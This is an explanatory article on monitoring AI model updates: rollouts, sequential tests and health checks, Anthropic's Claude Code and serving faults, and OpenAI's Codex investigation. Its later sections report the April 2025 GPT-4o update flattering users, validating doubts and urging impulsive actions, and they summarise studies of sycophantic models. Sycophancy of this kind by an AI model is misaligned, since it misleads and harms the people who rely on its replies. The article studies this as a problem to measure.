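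A 10% ramp for one week is more likely to give a significant result than a 5% ramp for two weeks, though most of the LinkedIn staff whom Xu and colleagues asked chose the two-week test. Many of the people who visit in the second week also visited in the first, so they add less information than new people would. By the formula, going from 5% to 10% divides the variance by 21.1/11.1 = 1.9, so the second week would have to bring in about 90% more users to match that. For almost all of LinkedIn's measures, the benefit of a longer test fell off sharply after one week.

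A small test can do more damage than a large one. If a change lowered revenue by 1%, LinkedIn could not detect it with a two-week test on 10% of users, but could with a two-day test on 50%. The smaller test would cost 1.4% of a day's revenue (0.01 × 0.10 × 14), and the larger one 1% (0.01 × 0.50 × 2).

Even a service with millions of users may need to test an update on a large share of them, because the update may affect only a small fraction. At LinkedIn, 60% of experiments affected fewer than a tenth of active users. Similarly, only people who upload legal contracts would test an update that changes how a chatbot reads them.

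An operator that changes the split during a test can be misled if it adds up the results across days. Suppose a tool has a million users a day, and 1% of them have the new version on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Both versions complete 80% of tasks on Friday and 60% on Saturday, because people bring different work. Over the two days, the new version completes 60.4% of its tasks and the old one 73.3%, although they are equally good, because nearly all use of the new version fell on Saturday. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Uber avoids it by comparing groups of equal size at every ramp. At a 1% ramp, for example, it compares the 1% of users who have the new version with 1% who have the old, and leaves the other 98% out of the analysis. Leaving them out nearly doubles the variance of the estimated difference. The operator could instead compare the versions within each day and then average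 the daily differences.

### Looking at the results early

An operator wants to stop a harmful update immediately, so its engineers will be tempted to check the results every hour. But ordinary statistical tests limit the chance of a false alarm to, say, 5% only if they check once, at the end. Even when two versions are equally good, the measured difference between them fluctuates as data arrive, and each extra check is another chance to mistake a large fluctuation for a real difference. According to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as the test and the checks continue indefinitely.

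Developers at the streaming service Netflix had been checking ordinary tests repeatedly. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, who work there, showed in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) how many false alarms this can cause in a test of limited length. They simulated 100 tests of two identical versions and checked the results after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. Two standard methods raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the tests, while a sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking, raised none.

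*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains such tests through betting. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each new result that the versions differ. If they don't differ, no bet makes money on average. In that case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α to at most α, as long as the bettor can't go into debt. With α = 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 20. Because this limit covers the whole course of the betting, the operator can check the results as often as it likes.

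A simple version shows the arithmetic. Pair each user of the new version with a user of the old one and record which of them did better, leaving out ties. The test stakes a fifth of its money on the old version every time, so its money is multiplied by 1.2 when the old version wins and by 0.8 when the new one does. If the versions are equal, these average out to 1. If the old version really wins 60% of the pairs, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of

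0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per pair. It reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.0 after about 150 pairs. If the old version wins only 55%, the best stake is a tenth, and the test needs about 600 pairs.

Zhou, Xie and Liu use this method to judge a model update on human-checked answers before users are involved. They test whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, and stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive. For live comparisons, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values that remain valid whenever someone looks at them. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method in a commercial Adobe product, and reports checking the method on thousands of real experiments.

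A sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the results, needs more data than a test with a single look. By the formulas that Lindon and colleagues give, with 10,000 observations in a group, its margin of error is about twice as wide, so matching the single look would take roughly four times as much data. For large faults, the benefit of stopping early far outweighs this loss of precision. One new version of the Netflix app made films start more slowly, and the sequential test detected this in about 65 seconds. Another stopped some devices from playing anything, which the test detected in about 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

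Lindon and colleagues also compare the whole range of outcomes instead of only the averages. Two versions of an app can have the same average delay while one causes very long waits more often, which mostly hurts people with slow connections. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot could give slightly better answers to most people and very bad ones to a few.

A sequential test can still go wrong if it treats every session as independent evidence. Zhao and colleagues checked Uber's data every hour for a week, 168 times, and found too many false alarms because sessions from the same person resemble each other. They then divided the users into ten groups and estimated the uncertainty from how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn, which brought false alarms below 5%. Chatbot operators need a similar correction, because one user may send hundreds of messages.

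Tracking many measures makes false alarms more likely, as checking the results many times does. An operator that tracks 100 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms from a harmless update. LinkedIn tracks over a hundred measures for most experiments. It applies the usual 5% threshold only to a handful of important ones and requires stronger evidence for the rest.

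### Automated health checks at Meta

Large companies release so many changes that people can't watch each one. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, automates this monitoring across thousands of services. Its Service Health Checker monitors every change to code or settings. A change typically goes first to a few machines or a small region. The checker collects measures such as the error rate from those machines and, in many of its checks, compares them with the same measures from machines still running the old version. If the difference exceeds a threshold, most of Meta's release systems roll the change back automatically, while some pause and call an engineer.

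Comparing machines over the same minutes removes the daily and weekly cycles and traffic surges that would set off a fixed limit. It works less well on very small groups, whose results fluctuate too much, so engineers can set the checker to skip a measure at the smallest ramps. False alarms were the main ongoing problem, because they delayed other releases and led engineers to ignore the checks. Meta began to measure how often each check was wrong, let engineers test new thresholds on 30 days of past data, and improved the default checks. Within a year, the false alarm rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. KL and colleagues also say that the checker prevents a significant number of incidents each year, but they don't report how many, or how many faults it missed.

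The default checks cover processor and memory use, crashes and errors. Most teams never changed them, so they became the most common checks in the company. For a language model, these defaults miss the plausible but wrong answers that Pan warned about. Teams can add their own measures, but Meta compares machines or regions rather than randomly chosen users, which limits what those measures can show. People in one region differ from people elsewhere, and if a user's requests go to machines running different versions, nobody can tell which version helped that user finish a project.

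The Claude faults of August 2025 show how hard it can be to notice bad answers. InfoQ reported that one of the three faults affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, yet the problem had at first looked like normal variation. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted which conversations engineers could read. Comparing randomly chosen groups of users might have revealed the problem sooner, but only if Anthropic had introduced the faulty changes to some groups before others.

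*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no automatic signal for wrong answers that works everywhere. It examined questions that an old version had answered correctly and the new one got wrong, and tested how many of these errors could be caught by sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Choosing requests by the new model's own confidence caught 40% of the errors after one update, on mathematics problems, but only 15.4% after another and none after a third, both on programming problems. The best signal differed from update to update, and an operator would not know in advance which one to use.

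Published advice for language models often describes only the first of LinkedIn's phases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while watching delays, errors and user feedback. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes an offline check, a background trial on copies of live requests and then a canary. A version that stays within agreed limits then goes to everyone. These steps are sensible for catching severe faults, and the gradual rollouts that Anthropic promised after the Claude Code faults could catch them too. But two days don't cover a weekly cycle, and at 5% the margin of error is more than twice that of an even split. *Safe Velocity* (2019), a guide from Microsoft, concludes that product teams benefit most when they combine phased rollouts with controlled experiments. For a model update,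 the operator would run health checks during the first small ramps, then spend a week or more at a larger ramp comparing how well the two groups of users get their work done.

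## Whether monitoring without a comparison group finds a worse model

After a full release, an operator can still watch error rates, delays, ratings and complaints, and keep running benchmarks on the live system. This monitoring finds some regressions within minutes and misses others for months.

Outright errors are the easiest to find. On 22 September 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 00:50 UTC. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the company announced an investigation seven minutes later, had identified the cause by 01:17 and ended the failures by 02:10. On 16 June, when about 10% of requests failed, Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes after the failures started, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The notices don't give a cause for either outage, but an update that made requests fail would look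 the same on the operator's charts.

A comparison group would have added little here. A working service fails very few requests, so a failure rate of 10% stands out at any time of year. The software also logs each failure, so nobody has to judge the answers. But it logs a worse answer from a model as a success, so counting failures would not detect it.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 lasted between 4 and 34 days. Anthropic gives these dates and effects:

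| Change | In place | Days | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that kept clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

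The 34 days don't measure how long it took to detect a problem, because Anthropic made the first change deliberately and announced it. Some users had complained that Opus 4.6 reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so the company lowered the default reasoning setting and explained why in a dialog box. When other users objected, it first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the new default. It reversed the decision on 7 April. Some users missed the announcement. In a Hacker News thread where Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team posted, one programmer reported noticing the change only when the output got much worse, and losing perhaps a day of work.

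The 15 days of the memory bug are a better guide to how long detection takes. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, before this bug existed, and still needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and because each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. By discarding old reasoning, the bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored results. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, a symptom that suggested a different cause.

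At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the faults. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the memory bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

The word limits lasted only four days, but by then engineers were already looking for causes of worse code. Anthropic had introduced the limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing that week with the one before would have mixed the effects of the two changes, and an improvement from the new model could have hidden the damage from the limits. The engineers later avoided this problem by running tests that removed single lines of the prompt.

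*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame for the decline, and that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic later promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to test every change to the system prompt on each model. It also reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, this time with access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.7 found the memory bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

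The soak periods and gradual rollouts that Anthropic has promised would limit how many people a fault reaches. But without a comparison group, complaints from a few thousand users would be as hard to interpret as complaints from everyone, and a one-week soak could have ended before engineers understood the memory bug. Anthropic evidently could give a change to only some of its users, since Nolan reports that in the same month it tested a different pricing page on about 2% of new sign-ups.

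### The serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the year before, but that time the faults were in the software and servers that run its models. Anthropic's report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first fault to 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished extending the correction to all platforms two weeks later.

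About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. Willison (2025) quotes a notice about what appears to be the same fault on Opus 4.1, where Anthropic ended it with a rollback after 56.5 hours. On Sonnet 4 it continued until 2 September.

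The third bug began at almost the same time. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable words, and a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chips) sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. Engineers exposed the bug when they removed an older workaround that had hidden it. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described the problems found so far as resolved. On 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms, Anthropic found that Opus 3 had the fault too.

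Users started to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. Complaints surged on 29 August, the day of the load balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two. Engineers make such changes routinely, and nobody expected this one to affect the quality of answers. A before-and-after chart would have shown the right date, but someone would still have had to work out which of the changes made around then was the cause.

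Anthropic was already releasing changes to small canary groups first, but this had not solved the problem either. It validated the changes mainly with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures, and its evaluations did not detect what users were reporting. The company has since begun to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. A randomised rollout would have needed a better measure of quality as well as a comparison group. It would also have helped only if Anthropic had used it for a routine routing change.

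### How a fault gets lost in the average

A fault that is serious for the people it affects can barely change the average for all users. Suppose it lowers the share of completed tasks by δ in a fraction f of sessions and has no effect on the rest. The overall average then falls by

f × δ + (1 − f) × 0 = fδ.

This dilution has a large effect on the amount of data an operator needs. With fδ in place of δ, Zhou, Lu and Shallah's rule of thumb for the number of observations in each group becomes

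n ≈ 16σ²/(fδ)² = (1/f²) × 16σ²/δ².

Detecting a fault that affects 10% of sessions takes 100 times as many sessions as detecting the same fault when it affects all of them. If the operator knows which sessions the fault can affect and examines only those, it takes only 10 times as many, because one session in ten is relevant.

For example, suppose users normally complete 70% of tasks, and a fault lowers this to 60% in the sessions it affects. The variance σ² is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so detecting a fault that affected every session would take 16 × 0.21/0.1² = 336 sessions per group. The table shows how this number grows as the fault affects a smaller share of sessions.

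| Share of sessions affected | Sessions per group, looking at the overall average | Sessions per group, if the operator can pick out the affected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 336 | 336 |
| 16% | 13,125 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 33,600 | 3,360 |
| 0.8% | 5.25 million | 42,000 |
| 0.25% | 54 million | 134,000 |

Dilution affects randomised tests too, but a large operator can overcome it there by collecting more data. More data does not remove ordinary week-to-week drift from a before-and-after comparison. If the completion rate usually drifts by one percentage point from week to week, a fault that lowers it by 10 points in 0.8% of sessions lowers the average by 0.08 points, and the drift will hide that change even in a billion sessions. The fault would have to affect well over 10% of sessions to stand out.

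*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated its coding tool Codex after complaints increased in the autumn of 2025, although the product's main measures and the staff's own use showed nothing wrong. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to work only on this for a week. They found several small causes but no single large one. One of these, a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

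Being able to examine parts of the traffic separately helped OpenAI. It changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact machine that had produced the answer, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also examined how users' hour-to-hour retention varied with the model, the time of day, the hardware and other factors. The results gave some support to evaluations that had found slightly worse performance on older hardware, and OpenAI then removed that hardware.

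Some of the apparent decline came from changes in how people worked. Users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and more of their sessions ran so long that the model had to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers accuracy. An operator looking only at average success could have blamed the new model for that part of the decline.

The investigation still missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traced it to a version released on 1 October 2025, which removed settings that some programs need to find their libraries. On the affected computers, those programs fell back on much slower methods without an error message. In one test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The fault affected only certain setups. OpenAI fixed it on 9 January 2026, 100 days after the release, when johnzfitch supplied a way to reproduce it.

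### Estimating an effect after everyone has the update

Statisticians have several ways to estimate an update's effect without assigning users at random. Each relies on an assumption to estimate how users would have done with the old version.

The simplest way to monitor an update without a comparison group is a before-and-after series. The analyst plots an outcome over several weeks before the update, extends the trend past the update, and compares this projection with what happened. This works if the trend would have continued without the update and if the analyst measured the outcome the same way throughout.

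Both conditions were in dispute in the best-known outside analysis of Claude Code. Rentier Digital reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published it on 2 April 2026, three weeks before Anthropic's own account, using data from 6,852 sessions. It found that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. bcherny replied that Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning or saving it in the logs, which had probably influenced the analysis. Anthropic had also made two real changes. On 9 February it introduced a mode in which the length of reasoning varied with the task, and in early March it lowered the default effort.

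A commenter who said they had written the analysis pointed to other signs in the logs, such as the model's ratio of file reads to edits. Anthropic later confirmed Laurenzo's claim that Claude Code had become worse for some work. But the logs weren't enough to determine how much of the drop in recorded reasoning came from each of these causes.

Difference-in-differences adds a group that did not get the update. If A and B are the average outcomes before and after for users who got it, and C and D are those for users who did not, the estimate is

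(B − A) − (D − C).

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group's outcomes with the change in the other's, so permanent differences between the groups don't affect the estimate, and neither does anything that moves both groups equally. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is only right if their outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is called the parallel trends assumption.

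freeCodeCamp demonstrates the method on simulated data for 50,000 users of an office tool. Some workplaces get an AI feature in week 20 and the rest in week 30, and the simulation gives it a true effect of five percentage points. Completed tasks rise from 59.2% to 64.3% in the first group and slip from 55.6% to 55.5% in the second, so the method gives an estimate of about five points. Comparing the two groups only after week 20 would have given 8.8, because the first group was better from the start.

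Analysts usually test the assumption by checking whether the groups moved together before the update. In the simulation, their trends differed by about 0.1 points a week, too little to distinguish from chance. But the midpoints of the periods before and after the launch are 15 weeks apart, so if the difference were real and continued, it would shift the estimate by about 1.4 points, more than a quarter of the true effect. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence for the assumption when the effect is small.

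Synthetic control replaces the single comparison group with a weighted mixture of several. Suppose that before an update in Canada, Canada's completion rate closely followed 0.7 times Australia's rate plus 0.3 times Ireland's. If Australia is at 72% and Ireland at 68% afterwards, Canada's expected rate is 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 68 = 70.8%. An actual rate of 69% would suggest that the update lowered the rate by 1.8 points. The method requires that the mixture closely matched Canada's rate before the update and would have continued to match it without the update.

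freeCodeCamp recommends synthetic control for upgrades that reach every user at once. But Australia and Ireland are useful in the example only because they still have the old version. After a worldwide release no country does, so the operator has to build the mixture from older data or from other products, whose users may behave quite differently.

A full release sometimes leaves some users unaffected, and they could serve as a comparison group. The 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's API, and two of the three faults in 2025 did not affect customers of Amazon's and Google's cloud services. But these customers do different work from other users, and Anthropic would have needed to know how well that work went.

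A better comparison may be possible within the product. The memory bug could affect only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so Anthropic could have compared how those sessions and uninterrupted ones changed after 26 March, for example in how often users had to repeat themselves. Between 26 March and 7 April, the lower default effort applied to both kinds of session, so it would not have biased the comparison if it affected both equally. Engineers can plan such a comparison before release if they know which sessions a change can affect.

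### A sensible comparison that gives the wrong answer

Suppose an operator gives all users of its chatbot a new model on 1 September. Only companies that use the old model through a cloud provider still have it. That month, students return to the chatbot with homework questions, which both models answer well. Few students use the cloud service.

| Group | August | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
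| Chatbot users, with the new model from September | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
| Cloud customers, with the old model | 80% | 81% | +1 point |
| Chatbot users, had they kept the old model | 70% | 74% | +4 points |

Chatbot users would have reached 74% without the new model, so it made things worse by two points. But the operator can see only the first two rows. A before-and-after comparison suggests that the model helped by two points, and difference-in-differences suggests that it helped by one.

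Difference-in-differences goes wrong by the amount that the two groups' trends would have differed without the update:

estimate = true effect + (trend for chatbot users − trend for cloud customers)

= −2 + (4 − 1) = +1.

More data would only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. The usual check, whether the two groups moved together before the update, could also miss the problem, since they might have done so all summer. The operator could look at the previous September, but a chatbot that has changed models several times since then may also have very different users. If the operator had kept a random group of chatbot users on the old model, there would have been students on both models, and the comparison would have shown 72% against 74%.

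### Which regressions monitoring finds quickly

Monitoring works well when a fault changes a measure by much more than that measure normally varies. Failed requests, crashes and long delays meet this condition, as do some bad answers once engineers know what to count. For example, people who write in English almost never want Thai characters in the middle of a reply, so even a few are suspicious. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after the 2025 fault.

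Faults that many people notice in ordinary use usually take days to find. Anthropic introduced one in Claude Code's software on 26 January 2026 and rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as it found the problem, according to Thariq, a member of the team. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update after about three days. However, Willison observed in 2025 that reports of a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, so an operator that rolled back an update whenever complaints rose would also withdraw good ones.

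A small loss of quality across many tasks is much harder to find, even with a fixed set of test questions, which removes the effect of changes in what users ask. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside service that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. With one day's results, the service can't distinguish a change in the success rate from chance unless it is at least about 13.8 percentage points. The threshold is 4.8 points with one week of results (350 tasks) and 2.3 points with four weeks (1,400 tasks).

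The threshold shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the four days of Claude Code's word limits would have given 200 tasks and a threshold of about 6.9 points. Anthropic later measured a drop of 3%. In the discussion where Thariq posted, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five times a day makes 1,500 runs, which an operator could easily afford and which would lower the daily threshold to roughly 2.5 points. But a test that starts each task afresh and finishes it without a break would never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause, however many tasks it includes.

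## Whether randomised tests measure the harms that matter

A randomised test shows an update's effect only on the outcomes that the operator measures. An update that pleases users but harms them in a way the operator doesn't measure may still do well in the test. For example, OpenAI tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, who liked it, but withdrew the update within days of releasing it because it flattered people so heavily.

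### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. As with Cursor's models, training makes well-rewarded replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its updates with several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies, and that the weight of each affects how the model behaves.

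For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy.

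The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks and generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, to those of a handful of others and were more likely to come back to it daily.

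According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone talked with HH and found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers.

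OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started a rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

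### Why users in the test liked it and the public did not

OpenAI tested its GPT‑4o update against a comparison group, and the update passed. The full release exposed the update's sycophancy in about three days, but the service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test measured approval and use, and flattery can raise both. A user in the test who disliked the praise could give a thumbs-down, but this would have lowered an average only slightly. After the full release, people could describe what bothered them in their own words and show each other the replies. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, so most people may have liked the update while a minority strongly disliked it.

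Releasing to all users was also a less reliable way to detect sycophancy than these three days suggest. The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. In March, he and other leaders had received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Yet GG had been in general use for about a month, and OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. The public noticed a sudden jump in flattery much faster than a gradual rise. A test of HH against GG could have measured that jump, but not the flattery that both versions shared.

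### Experiments on flattery

Researchers have since studied whether people generally prefer flattering models and how such models affect them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. In a set of cases where members of an online forum had agreed that the person asking for advice was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time.

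Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. A flattering version of the model approved of their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other version disapproved. The table shows how the flattering version changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

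| Participants' answer | Change with the flattering version |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% |

An A/B test based on the last two rows would have favoured the version that made people less willing to apologise. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a typical update, because it compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

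In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of the same model, then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the flattering version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

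More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to the resulting versions. Half of the participants discussed public policy with the model, and the others got its feedback on emails they had written. Naveed and Fain also ran each version on standard tests. Three of the four versions compare as follows:

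| Instructions to the model | Agrees with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushes back | Users' ratings for respect and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% | Lower than for the other versions |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% | Not significantly different from the most agreeable version |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% | Not significantly different from the default |

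An operator that relied on these ratings would reject the most accurate version. It might also accept the most agreeable one, because users seemed to like it as much as the default. But each study had only about 50 users per version. By the rule of thumb n ≈ 16σ²/δ², groups of that size are large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 4/√50 = 0.57 standard deviations or more, so the studies could have missed a moderate preference.

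In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found some evidence against the idea that users want ever more flattery. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI, after talking to an ordinary model, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected them to move further apart.

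The more sycophantic model weakened this effect, and participants rated it as less useful and less enjoyable. In this setting, an ordinary A/B test on users' ratings would have correctly favoured the less sycophantic model. People may be more open to counterarguments about an investment than about a quarrel with a friend. The studies also started from different levels of flattery, and users may welcome some praise but dislike too much of it.

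### Choosing updates by how many users return

Some critics argue that A/B tests will gradually make models better at keeping users, whether or not this helps them. An operator tries several versions, releases the one that brings most people back, and repeats this with the next update. Nobody has to intend the result. A simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose an update changes the number of return visits by

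R = h + f,

where h comes from better help and f from flattery. Suppose also that h and f vary independently from one candidate to the next, follow the same normal distribution and average zero. Then among candidates with the same R, the average contribution of flattery is R/2. The best of five candidates will typically be 1.16 standard deviations above the average on R, and flattery will account for half of that lead. Flattery therefore tends to rise with every release, alongside real improvements.

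OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the company's interest in return visits by telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they show "ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since h also raises R, but the number of visits alone can't separate the two causes.

Defenders of randomised tests usually answer critics that the operator chose the wrong outcome to measure and can choose a better one. If the operator could measure how much of a rise in visits came from flattery and subtract it, it would select updates only on what remained, and flattery would no longer rise on average. Giving up randomised tests wouldn't solve the problem. An operator that released every update to everyone and kept those after which visits rose would also be selecting for flattery, only less accurately, because visits also change for other reasons. OpenAI had already rewarded the model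 for users' approval while training its April 2025 update, before the A/B test began.

Measuring sycophancy looks feasible. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for users and tests it on chatbots with high and low sycophancy. Ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. Even if an update raised the score by a tenth as much, 0.23 standard deviations, an operator could detect the change with answers from only about 300 people in each group (16/0.23²).

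However, users may overlook subtler flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". So an operator could also have another model read a sample of conversations from each group and count how often the chatbot approves of what the user did. Cheng and colleagues used this method to compare the 11 models.

A better outcome measure helps only if somebody thinks of it beforehand. OpenAI had already thought about sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. For harms that nobody has foreseen, the operator could invite written comments from both groups. If a complaint comes much more often from users of the new version, the update probably caused the problem. This would keep some of the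 advantage of a full release, in which users can report anything, while exposing fewer people to the fault.

### Novelty effects and slow harms

A test that is too short can give misleading results even if it measures a well-chosen outcome. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes two common reasons: people respond strongly to something unfamiliar and then lose interest (a novelty effect), or the benefits of a change appear only once people are used to it (a primacy effect).

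We can write the effect of an update after t days as

E(t) = L + N × 2^(−t/d),

where L is the lasting effect, N is the extra response on the first day and d is the number of days in which this extra response halves. Suppose a more talkative chatbot lowers users' satisfaction by 1 point in the long run, but its novelty adds 4 points at first and halves every week.

| Week of the test | Average effect on satisfaction |
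|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 |
| 2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.6 |

An operator that stopped the test after one week would release a version that users will come to like less. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends looking for a steady trend in the daily results. But other effects that change over time can produce the same trend, and on any day the test includes both newcomers and people who have used the new version many times. The operator can measure the novelty effect itself by comparing these two groups.

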